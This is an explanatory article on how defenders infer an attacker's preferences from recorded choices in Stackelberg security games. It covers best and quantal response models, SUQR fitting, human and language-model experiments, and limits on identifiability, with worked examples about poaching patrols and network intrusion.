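# Inferring an adversary's preferences from observed choices and how much data it takes

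## What does it mean to infer an attacker's preferences?

Inferring an adversary's preferences from observed choices means using a record of what an opponent did to estimate what the opponent wants. A park authority may have years of patrol logs that show where its rangers went and where they found snares. A company may have logs of which machines intruders targeted and which machines its staff were watching at the time. Each is a defender, the party that protects something from an attacker. The defender uses its records to try to estimate the attacker's utility function, a numerical scale of how much the attacker values each option. If the waterhole scores 2 for a poacher and the forest edge scores 1, the poacher would rather set snares at the waterhole. The defender can also use the scale to work out how much extra guarding would change the poacher's mind.

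Inferring an attacker's preferences draws on economics, game theory and machine learning. The practical question is how many of the attacker's past choices a defender must see before the estimate is good enough to act on.

### The security game

Much of the research uses a model called the Stackelberg security game, after the economist von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm gains an advantage by committing to its output before a rival chooses. The defender has n targets and too few guards to protect them all. It moves first and commits to a defence, which sets each target's coverage, the probability that the defender protects it. The attacker observes the defence and then picks a target. In the version that *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes, the attacker knows only the odds of each deployment, not where the guards are today. For example, a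 poacher may have noticed that rangers visit the waterhole two days in five but cannot tell whether they will come this morning.

A defender can benefit from letting the odds become known. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala show this with a small game in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009). If both players move at once, the first player earns 2. If the first player instead commits to a coin toss between its two actions, and the second player knows this, the second player's best reply changes and the first player earns 3.5 on average.

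The model is workable because payoffs in most versions depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard was there, as Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Stackelberg Security Games*. The defender may be randomising over more than 10³³ possible deployments, as in one model of airport passenger screening, but only the n coverage numbers matter to the attacker. The same survey lists the systems that agencies have used: randomised checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport from 2007, schedules for US air marshals from 2009, Coast Guard patrols in several American ports, and PAWS, an assistant for anti-poaching patrols that its developers tested in Malaysia and in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) applies the same structure to drones over a city.

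Poaching and computer intrusion are the two settings that recur below, and each fits the model imperfectly for a different reason. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, note that protected areas yield far more attack data than airports, but that poachers put less effort into each attack and generally do little surveillance beforehand. The assumption that the attacker has observed the defence is therefore weakest for poaching, which provides the most data. In computer security, the targets are machines or accounts, and coverage is the chance that the defender is inspecting a machine when the intruder arrives. Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *From physical security to cybersecurity*, treat this as the same problem as in physical security, where the defender has too few resources to cover every target. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target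 Defense* (2020) builds on the same game for a defender who keeps changing a system's configuration. However, an intruder may follow a plan with many steps, and a single choice of target then describes the attack only crudely.

Defenders face a persistent problem in working out how much the attacker can see. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines a defender who does not know this, and so cannot tell whether to plan for an attacker who has watched the patrols or one who acts without having seen them.

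### One patrol, three sites

A small example will serve throughout. One patrol guards three sites, A, B and C, and divides its days among them, so that the three coverage probabilities add up to 1. At each site the attacker collects a reward if the patrol is elsewhere and suffers a penalty if the patrol is there. De Nittis and Trovò give the standard formula for the attacker's expected utility at coverage x:

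utility = x × penalty + (1 − x) × reward

For site A, with a reward of 2 and a penalty of −1, that comes to 2 − 3x.

| Site | Reward, patrol absent | Penalty, patrol present | Utility at coverage x | With coverage ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | With coverage 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 2 − 3x | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2x | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −2x | −0.67 | 0 |

An attacker who always chooses the option with the highest utility is playing a best response. Against an even split of the patrol, the best response is to attack A, for an expected gain of 1. A defender who knew the table could do much better by spending 60% of the patrol's time at A, 40% at B and none at C. The attacker could then expect to gain at most 0.2. No other division of a single patrol can lower that maximum, because bringing A below 0.2 takes more than 60% of the patrol's time and bringing B below 0.2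 takes more than 40%. Sinha and colleagues work through a similar case with two guards and four targets, where the best defence covers the targets with probabilities of 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, and the attacker expects to gain nothing at any of them.

The defender in the example knows only its own past coverage and where the attacks happened. From these it has to recover the numbers in the table's fourth column, or enough of them to choose a good defence.

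### Why a forecast of attacks is not enough

A defender who ignores utilities and simply guards the places with the most past attacks can fail to stop an attacker who responds to the new patrols. Suppose the park has always split its patrol evenly, and a best-responding attacker has gone to A every time. The park then sends the patrol to A every day. Now A is worth −1 to the attacker, C is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so the attacks move to B, which has no recorded attacks.

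The count fails because it describes behaviour under one defence, and the defender has just replaced that defence with another. A utility function has coverage as one of its inputs, so the defender can put in a coverage that nobody has tried and read off the likely response. (The even-split records would not suffice to estimate the utilities either. They show that A beats B and C when all three have coverage of one third, and very little else.)

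Economists make the same distinction about government policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate models that summarise behaviour from models that recover the preferences behind it, and argue that only the second kind supports predictions about policies with no close precedent. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been so high for so long that past data contain almost no variation from which to forecast the effects of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Rawat and Rust also grant that a summary of behaviour can forecast well if past policy has varied enough,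 so a park that has already varied its patrols widely has less need to infer attackers' utilities.

In the early 1970s, while the BART rail system was under construction, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed Bay Area travellers and modelled how they chose among the existing ways of getting to work. As he recounts in Access Magazine, his team used the model to forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, and these errors seem to have partly cancelled. Commuters also have no motive to mislead a transport planner, whereas an attacker may want to mislead a defender.

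The defender can use a utility function to reason about untried defences, but only by making assumptions about how the attacker turns utilities into choices. If those assumptions are wrong, the extrapolation is wrong too, and the defender may be unable to detect the error in records from the old defence.

### Features, errors and guarantees

Estimating a separate number for every target is wasteful when targets resemble one another. A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as the density of animals at a site, its distance from the road, or the coverage it receives. A weight is how much the attacker cares about that feature. An attacker has linear preferences if utility is a weighted sum of d known features:

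u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

An intruder's features might be the value of the data on a machine, the number of unpatched flaws in it, and the chance that someone is monitoring it. If the same weights apply to every machine, attacks on one give information about all the others, including those nobody has attacked yet. The three-site example also has linear preferences, but each site has its own starting value and its own sensitivity to coverage, which makes six unknown numbers. *Three Strategies to Success*, by Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, uses this form. Many poaching studies instead use subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), which has only three weights, one each for coverage, reward and penalty, shared across all targets. SUQR could not reproduce the example exactly, because an extra tenth of coverage lowers the attacker's utility by 0.3 at A but only 0.2 at B.

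*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) defines two kinds of error for a learner who sees someone choose between pairs of options. Prediction error is the probability that the estimated utility and the true one disagree about which option is better. Recovery error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true weights. A defender's estimate can have low prediction error and high recovery error. Suppose the park estimates A's utility as 3 − 3x when it is really 2 − 3x, and gets B and C right. When coverage is split evenly, A is the attacker's best target under both the estimate and the truth, so every prediction is correct although one of the six numbers is off by 1. The park then shifts to coverage of 0.7 at A and 0.3 at B. Under the estimate, A is still the better target, at 0.9 against 0.4 for B, but A's true utility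 is −0.1, so the attacker goes to B.

How the data are collected also matters. A defender can learn passively from choice situations as they occur, for instance by reading ten years of old patrol logs, or actively by selecting the situations, for instance by halving the coverage at B for a month to see who turns up. Ge and colleagues let their active learner present any pair of options. This is easy to do with survey respondents but can be expensive with poachers.

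Learners are usually judged by the standard of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The defender chooses a tolerable error ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ. Under a PAC guarantee, the error after N observations is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the park would mispredict at most one choice in twenty, with at most a 1% chance that unrepresentative records make its error higher. The sample complexity is the smallest number of observations with which any method can meet this guarantee. Researchers prove how this number grows, but rarely its exact value. Ge and colleagues call learning efficient if N grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features.

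A PAC guarantee about prediction covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Haghtalab and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness for security, because a defender whose records come mostly from poor defences may learn to predict responses to those defences very accurately and still be unable to find a good one. They aim instead for estimates that are accurate at every level of coverage, so that the defender can predict responses to any defence. This standard is harder to meet than ordinary prediction, but a defender planning to change defences needs it.

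### Where the methods come from

The oldest source of methods for inferring preferences from choices is the economics of consumer choice. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first, and should not reveal the opposite on another day. In 1967 Sydney Afriat turned this into a test for a finite list of purchases, giving the exact condition under which some utility function could account for all of them. Afriat's condition is stated in terms of utility, although Samuelson had hoped to rid the theory of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). In a security game, coverage plays the role of price. By raising coverage at one site, the defender learns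 what the attacker will give up to avoid it.

Real people are not that consistent, and psychologists and economists, among them Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, developed theories in which choice is probabilistic. McFadden made these theories practical with random-utility models, in which each option's utility includes a part that the observer cannot see, so better options are chosen more often, but not always. One of the first applications resembled the defender's problem. In 1964 McFadden helped a graduate student who wanted to work out how California's transport department made decisions, using data on the freeway routes it had selected. The quantal response model of attackers is also a random-utility model.

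Computer scientists came to the question by studying robots and sequences of actions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward function, the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function, from observed behaviour that is optimal for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also argues that recovering rewards helps in new situations, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied course of action useless while the reward function behind it still applies. Attackers can use the method too. Arora and Doshi list the example of getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimates travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

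Until 2009, the standard calculations for security games took the attacker's payoffs as given. That year, Letchford and colleagues let the leader learn by committing to a strategy, observing the follower's best response, adjusting, and repeating until it knew enough to compute its best commitment. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, a later paper, credits them with the first algorithm of this kind. They assumed that the follower was either new in each round or short-sighted, so it had no reason to mislead the leader. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia applied the approach to security games because inaccurate estimates of an attacker's payoffs can make a defence markedly inefficient. By the time Haghtalab and colleagues wrote, wildlife agencies had accumulated enough records that machine learning was replacing expert judgement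 as the main way to estimate what poachers want. They modelled an attacker who is not perfectly rational and chooses among targets with probabilities that depend on utility. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), Wu, Fang and colleagues extended this analysis from security games to leader–follower games in general, including those where the leader is a shopping platform setting prices.

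## How does a single choice reveal what an attacker wants?

What a defender can learn from one attack depends on how it thinks the attacker chooses. With coverage of 0.5 at A, 0.3 at B and 0.2 at C, the three sites from the earlier example are worth 0.5, 0.4 and −0.4 to the attacker. The defender does not know these values, only that someone attacked A.

### Inequalities from best response

If the attacker always picks the best option, then A was worth at least as much as B and at least as much as C. Write a site's utility as c + s × coverage, where c is its value when no patrol ever comes and s is its sensitivity to coverage. The defender has learned that

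c_A + 0.5 s_A ≥ c_B + 0.3 s_B

c_A + 0.5 s_A ≥ c_C + 0.2 s_C

Both inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so each rules out every candidate utility on one side of a flat boundary. For an attacker with feature weights w, the first inequality becomes w · (f_A − f_B) ≥ 0, where f_A and f_B are the two sites' feature lists. An attack on one of n targets yields n − 1 such inequalities.

The inequalities from a single choice don't show how much better A is than B or C, or whether B is better than C. Even if A beats B by 0.1 and C by 0.9, the two inequalities look alike. A site that the attacker never picks may have fallen just short every time, or it may be worthless. Observing more attacks under the same coverage does not help, because a best-responding attacker would choose A again.

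Real records soon contradict the best-response assumption. Suppose the next two attacks, under the same coverage, target B and C. The inequalities from all three attacks can then hold only if the three sites are worth exactly the same. A defender who kept the assumption would conclude that the attacker is indifferent between sites whose utilities differ by as much as 0.9.

People do choose this inconsistently. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for a game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport (*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*). Players saw eight gates with three guards behind them and were told each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard. They earned a cent for every point they won. At least 80 people played each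 of 70 versions. In at least two-thirds of their choices, players did not open the gate with the highest expected utility.

### Quantal response

The usual remedy is quantal response, in which the attacker picks target i with probability

P_i = exp(β u_i) / Σ_j exp(β u_j)

The sum is over all targets, and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the attacker's choices depend on utility. At β = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the formula approaches best response.

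One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the attacker misjudges each option a little, perceiving u_i + g_i/β instead of u_i, and picks the option that looks best. The errors g_i are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Then exp(−(βu_i + g_i)) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate exp(βu_i), and the option with the highest perceived utility has the shortest wait. The chance that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the formula above.

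The formula also follows if the attacker makes no errors but finds precision costly. Let it choose the probabilities P_i so as to maximise

β Σ P_i u_i − Σ P_i ln P_i

The second part, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when the attacker spreads its attacks evenly. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives ln P_i = βu_i + a constant, which leads to the same formula. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) describes these choices as the most random ones that still earn the attacker a given average utility. Records of attacks cannot settle which account is right, since both predict the same frequencies.

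Dividing the formula for one target by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives the equation on which most estimation rests:

ln(P_A / P_B) = β(u_A − u_B)

The left side is the log-odds of an attack on A rather than B, so attack frequencies measure how strongly the attacker prefers one site to another. With β = 1 and coverage of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18. If 100 attacks split 43, 39 and 18, the defender calculates ln(43/39) = 0.10 and ln(43/18) = 0.87, close to the true gaps of 0.1 and 0.9. A defender who assumed best response would have inferred from the same record that the attacker was indifferent among the three sites.

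A single attack now rules out no hypothesis, but it does change their relative probabilities. An attack on C has a probability of 0.18 under the true utilities and 0.33 if the attacker is indifferent, so it favours indifference by a factor of nearly two. It takes many attacks to outweigh misleading ones like this.

Noise in an attacker's choices helps most in learning about options that a perfectly rational attacker would never choose. Wu and colleagues construct a game in which the follower has one option worth 1 and another worth 0.9, whatever the leader does. A leader who expects the follower always to choose the better option picks the action that earns the leader 1.1 in that case. If the follower chooses the 0.9 option by mistake, the leader loses 99. At β = 7.6, a value they cite from human experiments, the follower would make this mistake 32% of the time and the leader would lose about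 31 on average. But the leader would also learn from those mistakes how close the two options are in value.

Only differences in utility affect the probabilities, and β and the utilities enter only as a product. A defender therefore can't infer the scale of the utilities from choices alone and has to set it by convention.

### SUQR and how to fit it

Quantal response turns utilities into probabilities but does not specify what goes into a utility. Early studies used the expected utility from the table of three sites, which multiplies the chance of meeting a patrol by the penalty. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced it with a plain weighted sum:

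u = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

This is SUQR with β set to 1, since the weights can absorb it. Adding a probability to a reward is odd in decision theory, because a patrol should matter more where there is more to lose. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb instead of multiplying.

Records from the field rarely include an attacker's rewards and penalties. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, observe that everything about a target except its coverage usually stays fixed, so they merge the rest into one constant per target. In their generalised SUQR, target i has utility w₁x_i + c_i, where x_i is its coverage. The log-odds against a reference target n are then

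ln(P_i / P_n) = w₁(x_i − x_n) + (c_i − c_n)

The linear form that Haghtalab and colleagues study goes further by giving every target its own sensitivity to coverage. It fits the three-site example exactly, which neither SUQR nor generalised SUQR can do.

| Form of utility | Utility of target i | Numbers to estimate, n targets | With 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUQR | w₁x_i + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty | 3 | 3 |
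| Generalised SUQR | w₁x_i + c_i | n | 3 |
| Separate sensitivities | s_i x_i + c_i | 2n − 1 | 5 |

(The constants count for n − 1 numbers, not n, because only the differences between them affect behaviour.)

The standard way to estimate the numbers is maximum likelihood. For any candidate weights, the model assigns a probability to each attack in the record. The defender picks the weights that make the whole record most probable, which means maximising

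log L = Σ N_t ln P_t

where N_t is the number of attacks on target t. If coverage changed during the period, the defender adds up one such expression for each defence. For SUQR the function is concave, as Nguyen and colleagues show, so it has no false peaks and ordinary optimisation software will find the best weights. Statisticians call the procedure conditional logistic regression.

At the best-fitting weights, the model's average for each feature over the attacked targets equals the average in the record. In the three-site example, the attacked sites have an average coverage of 0.37, while the three sites together average 0.33, because the best sites have the most patrols. A regression with coverage as its only feature could match the 0.37 only by giving coverage a positive weight, wrongly implying that patrols attract poachers. A similar mistake can occur even when the model includes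 rewards. De Nittis and Trovò describe a series of experiments in which every SUQR fit gave coverage a positive weight, although the players mostly attacked places with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers responded by modeling perceived coverage as a curved function of true coverage.

### Which model fits people?

Best response and quantal response always predict the same gate as the most likely choice, so Yang and colleagues found that both were wrong about it equally often, or nearly so, in the airport game. The two models differ in how they spread the remaining choices. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of attacks across the eight gates, where 0 is a perfect match and 1.41 is the worst possible. On games they had not used for fitting, the distance was 0.76 for best response and about 0.22 for quantal response.

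Nguyen and colleagues then compared quantal response with SUQR in the same game. They estimated the SUQR weights from 33 people who each played 10 games, and tested the predictions on 100 other sets of rewards and penalties. For each set, they used a chi-squared test to check whether the actual choices differed from the prediction by more than chance would explain. Quantal response with expected utility passed on 8% of the sets and SUQR on 51%. A version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's own reward and penalty, passed on 44%.

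SUQR did much better than quantal response, but the comparison was not quite even, because SUQR's weights came from games in the same earlier study as the test sets, while quantal response used a β of 0.76 from previous work. SUQR still failed on about half of the sets.

The whole project covered 547 people and 11,102 games. The participants included 27 serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, a group closer to real adversaries. Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights for these experts and again for Mechanical Turk workers in a larger game with 24 targets and 9 guards. The last column below, calculated by dividing the weights, shows how much extra reward would make up for an extra tenth of coverage.

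| Players | Coverage weight | Reward weight | Penalty weight | Reward points that offset 0.1 of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turk workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Turk workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

Coverage matters most in all three groups. The weights vary a good deal across the groups, by more than half for coverage, but the trade-off between coverage and reward is steadier. A defender who borrows weights from another setting should probably trust the trade-off more than the predicted frequencies.

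Published values of β are harder to compare because β depends on the units of the payoffs. With rewards and penalties between −10 and 10, Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.77 for the Turk workers and 0.91 for the experts, who were somewhat more consistent but still far from perfect. For utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wu and colleagues cite 7.6 from some experiments and a range of 4 to 16 from others. The 7.6 looks like the familiar 0.76 multiplied by 10. If so, it may be too low, since payoffs in the airport game span 20 points and a full rescaling would multiply β by 20, giving about 15. The range matters in practice because, when one target is better than another by 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, a β of 4 implies odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favour and a β of 16 implies odds of 5 to 1.

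Abbasi, Short and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015). To study thieves who look for openings as they move around, they built a treasure hunt on a metro map. Each of 167 players travelled between six stations collecting stars while two officers patrolled. Players could see what share of their time an officer spent at each station, but not where the officers were at that moment. A player who encountered an officer lost only the stars from that visit. The researchers fitted their models to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

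On the test data, perfect rationality had a weighted error of 0.86 and quantal response with expected reward had 0.79. (The measure is the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares of moves, divided by the sum of the actual shares.) A basic SUQR model, with weights for stars, coverage, distance and the number of connections, reduced the error to 0.72, and the best model reduced it to 0.68. The best model was significantly better than quantal response (p = 0.005) but not significantly better than basic SUQR (p = 0.34), and basic SUQR's advantage over quantal response was borderline (p = 0.07). The ranking agrees with that of Nguyen and colleagues, but most of the error remained even with the best model.

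The best model drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people handle risk, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Abbasi and colleagues found the reverse in their players, who discounted coverage below about 0.13 and exaggerated coverage above that. With the fitted curve, coverage of 0.05 counts as 0.03 and coverage of 0.3 counts as 0.45. De Nittis and Trovò report the same shape from the experiments that had produced positive coverage weights. Yang and colleagues had earlier fitted prospect theory to the airport game and did not find this shape, but they had searched only among curves that exaggerate small probabilities.

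If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, rare patrols deter less than their frequency suggests, and moderately frequent ones deter more. But both results come from online games that showed players the percentages, while poachers have to guess coverage from what they see.

### Objections to the logit form

Economists call the exponential formula the logit. Its best-known weakness follows from the log-odds equation, in which the odds of A against B depend only on A and B, whatever else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the park redraws its map and splits site A, a waterhole, into an east bank and a west bank, each with A's old utility and coverage. The formula now gives each bank a probability of 0.30, so the waterhole's share of attacks rises from 0.43 to 0.60 and B's falls from 0.39 to 0.27, even though only the map has changed. A poacher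 who chooses a site first and then a bank would still go to B 39% of the time. The formula goes wrong because its derivation from noise assumes a separate error for each option, but someone who overrates the waterhole will overrate both banks. Parks that divide their land into grid cells face this problem whenever they choose the cell size.

Yang and colleagues have some evidence that real choices violate the property, although they do not present it as a test. They added a bonus for the gate with the least coverage, and the fitted bonus more than doubled the odds of an attack there. Whether a gate is the least covered depends on all the other gates, so opening a new, weakly guarded gate would change the odds between two old ones. The bonus improved the fit only slightly, reducing the distance on new games from 0.22 to 0.21.

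A more basic objection is that the choices may come from people with different preferences. Nguyen and colleagues fit one set of weights to a whole population because they have too few choices from each person. But a split of 43, 39 and 18 could equally come from 100 poachers who each have a firm favourite. The frequencies would then measure how many poachers prefer each site, not how strongly anyone prefers it. Under quantal response, a slightly heavier patrol at A moves some attacks elsewhere, whereas poachers with firm favourites keep attacking the same site until the patrol is heavy enough to make them switch. A defender can tell these cases apart if it knows which attacks came from the same person. Companies sometimes know this about intruders, but parks seldom know who set which snares.

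Functions other than the exponential can also fit the choices well. Abbasi and colleagues tried a rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its expected reward raised to a power. Like the logit, this rule has one parameter, and it fitted slightly better. Researchers still use the logit largely because it is easy to fit and plan against. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), for example, use it in *Beyond Best Response* to model attackers who face decoy machines on a network.

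### Choices by language models

All the evidence so far is about people. Three studies from 2026 examine whether quantal response also describes language models, which matters if the attacker is a software agent built on one. None uses a security game in which the model is given the coverage and picks a target.

Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models in twelve two-player games with two actions per player. They fitted a logit equilibrium, in which each player responds by the quantal formula to how often the other actually chooses each action. The average mismatch between the fitted and actual choices, on a scale where 0 is perfect, was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for models playing each other. Part of that difference may arise because the human figures are averages over groups of players, which are smoother. An equilibrium also requires each player to anticipate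 the other correctly, so a bad fit does not prove that the choice formula is wrong. An attacker who has observed the defence has less to anticipate.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, examined bluffing in a game of claims and challenges. They found that a model's own average rate of bluffing predicted its later choices at least as well as any version of quantal response they tried. They conclude that a fitted β summarises one model under one set of payoffs and should not be read as a measure of its rationality.

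*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) shows most directly why choice frequencies can mislead. Six models played a game in which one player wins by matching the other's action. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either action, all six models, after reasoning, chose the action listed first in the prompt at least 96% of the time. Foster had varied the order, so the pooled choices split evenly and looked random. When one action carried a much larger prize, the models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% in a human experiment with the same payoffs. Without reasoning, the letters used to label the actions also affected the choices. One model chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F.

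A defender could treat the order of the options as another feature, but would need to know what the attacking model's prompt looked like. If the model nearly always repeats its choice, best-response inequalities may be more useful than log-odds, unless the options are so close in value that their order determines the choice.

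## What can an attacker's choices never reveal?

With unlimited records, a defender would know exactly how often the attacker picks each site under every defence tried so far, but not the attacker's utility function, because many utility functions lead to the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data on behaviour determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it down to a set. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this precise by grouping together all reward functions that would produce the same data. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data can find only the group that contains the true reward function.

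How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the estimate is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same with those that leave a later decision the same. If every utility function that fits the data leads to the same best defence, the defender can ignore the ambiguity.

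### Shifts and scales

If coverage is again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sites A, B and C are worth 0.5, 0.4 and −0.4 to the attacker and, with β = 1, attract 43%, 39% and 18% of attacks. Adding the same number to all three utilities does not change these shares. Wu and colleagues show that in leader–follower games generally, one can add a different constant to the follower's utilities for each of the leader's actions without changing the follower's choices. For example, a poacher might hate every day on which the patrol is at A, even when striking elsewhere, and the choice of site would never reveal it. Wu and colleagues also prove that the leader's best strategy is the same whichever constants are right.

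Their proof assumes that the attacker always attacks something. Suppose the attacker can also stay at home, for a utility of 0. With the original utilities, the attacker would stay at home 21% of the time, and subtracting 1 from the utility of every attack would raise that to 42%. A list of snares contains only attacks, so the park cannot use it to distinguish these two attackers or to work out how much coverage would keep poachers out altogether. To do either, the park would also have to record the occasions when someone could have attacked and did not.

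Doubling the utilities and halving β also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Utilities of 1, 0.8 and −0.8 with β = 0.5 again give 43%, 39% and 18%. This is harmless while the defender uses the two estimates together, but it can cause errors when the defender pools records of different quality. Suppose the odds of an attack on A rather than C are 2.5 by day and 1.6 by night. Poachers may care less about the difference at night, or they may choose less carefully. If they choose less carefully, a defender who uses one β for both periods will misjudge the utilities. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines a similar problem with several kinds of human feedback, in simulations and a user study. Fitting β separately to each kind gave better estimates of the reward, while assuming that people were more rational than they were could make the estimates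 much worse. To measure β on its own, a defender needs at least one choice for which it already knows the utilities.

### Features and sites that the records cannot separate

Parks tend to send patrols where the animals are. Suppose three sites have animal densities of 1, 3 and 6 and coverage of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A cautious poacher has a weight of 1 on density and −5 on coverage, which makes the sites worth 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A fearless poacher has a weight of 0.5 on density and ignores patrols, and the sites are again worth 0.5, 1.5 and 3. No amount of data from this defence can tell the two apart. Yet if the park splits its patrol evenly, the odds that the cautious poacher will attack the densest site rather than the middle one rise from 4.5 to 20, while the fearless poacher's odds stay at 4.5. The park can find out which kind it faces by patrolling against the usual pattern for a while. (Features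 that move almost together leave the weights identifiable but hard to estimate.)

Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward for each choice to the logarithm of its observed probability always reproduces the observed behaviour. For A, B and C, with observed probabilities of 43%, 39% and 18%, this gives rewards of −0.84, −0.94 and −1.71. These rewards fit the data perfectly but don't show how the attacker would respond to a change in coverage.

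Some options never compete with each other in the records. Suppose poachers from a northern village can reach only A and B, while poachers from a southern village can reach only C and D. The records show how A compares with B and how C compares with D, but C could be worth 10 more than A or 10 less. If a new road connects the two areas, the defender cannot predict where the attacks will go. Assuming everyone has the same feature weights helps, because the weights estimated within each area then apply across both. But the records still cannot identify the weight of a feature that is constant within each area, such as the distance to the border. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the human comparisons used to train language models, which identify differences in reward only across the comparisons that people made.

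Some preferences also stay hidden when an attacker rarely errs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that learns by trial and error, and assumes only that it has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as if it had known the best choice. An observer can then learn which action the agent prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how it ranks the others. If the agent chooses by quantal response, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, more accurately for situations the agent visits often. But exact quantal response is a strong assumption for a learner, because it requires the agent to already know the value of every option.

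### Beliefs and mistakes

The attacker acts on the coverage it believes a site has, which may differ from the true coverage. Suppose coverage at A is 0.5. An informed attacker whose utility from attacking A is 2 − 3x, where x is coverage, expects 0.5. A misinformed attacker with utility 1.4 − 3x who believes coverage is 0.3 also expects 0.5. If they agree about the other sites, they make the same choices. If the park then publishes its true patrol rates, A is still worth 0.5 to the informed attacker but falls to −0.1 for the misinformed one, who may move to B. A defender who wrongly assumes the attacker knows the true coverage would therefore underestimate how much publishing it could deter attacks on A.

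An observer who knows what people want can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win the game. Given that goal, the direction of a serve can reveal how the player thinks it affects the chance of winning. Defenders seldom know an attacker's aims so precisely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats both the agent's utility and its cost of gathering information before acting as unknown. Choices across several environments yield inequalities that constrain the two together, which leaves a set of possible utility and cost pairs.

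*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and errors together for language models playing repeated games. Besides preferences, its statistical model has parameters for how much the player discounts the future, how precisely it chooses, how strongly it tends to repeat its own choices, how often it plans only one step ahead, and how often it lapses. Bayesian inference spreads the uncertainty over all of them. This prevents false confidence about the preferences, but it cannot distinguish explanations that predict the same choices.

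A mistake can also be informative if the observer knows what kind of mistake it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), there are two rewards near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them from its path. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

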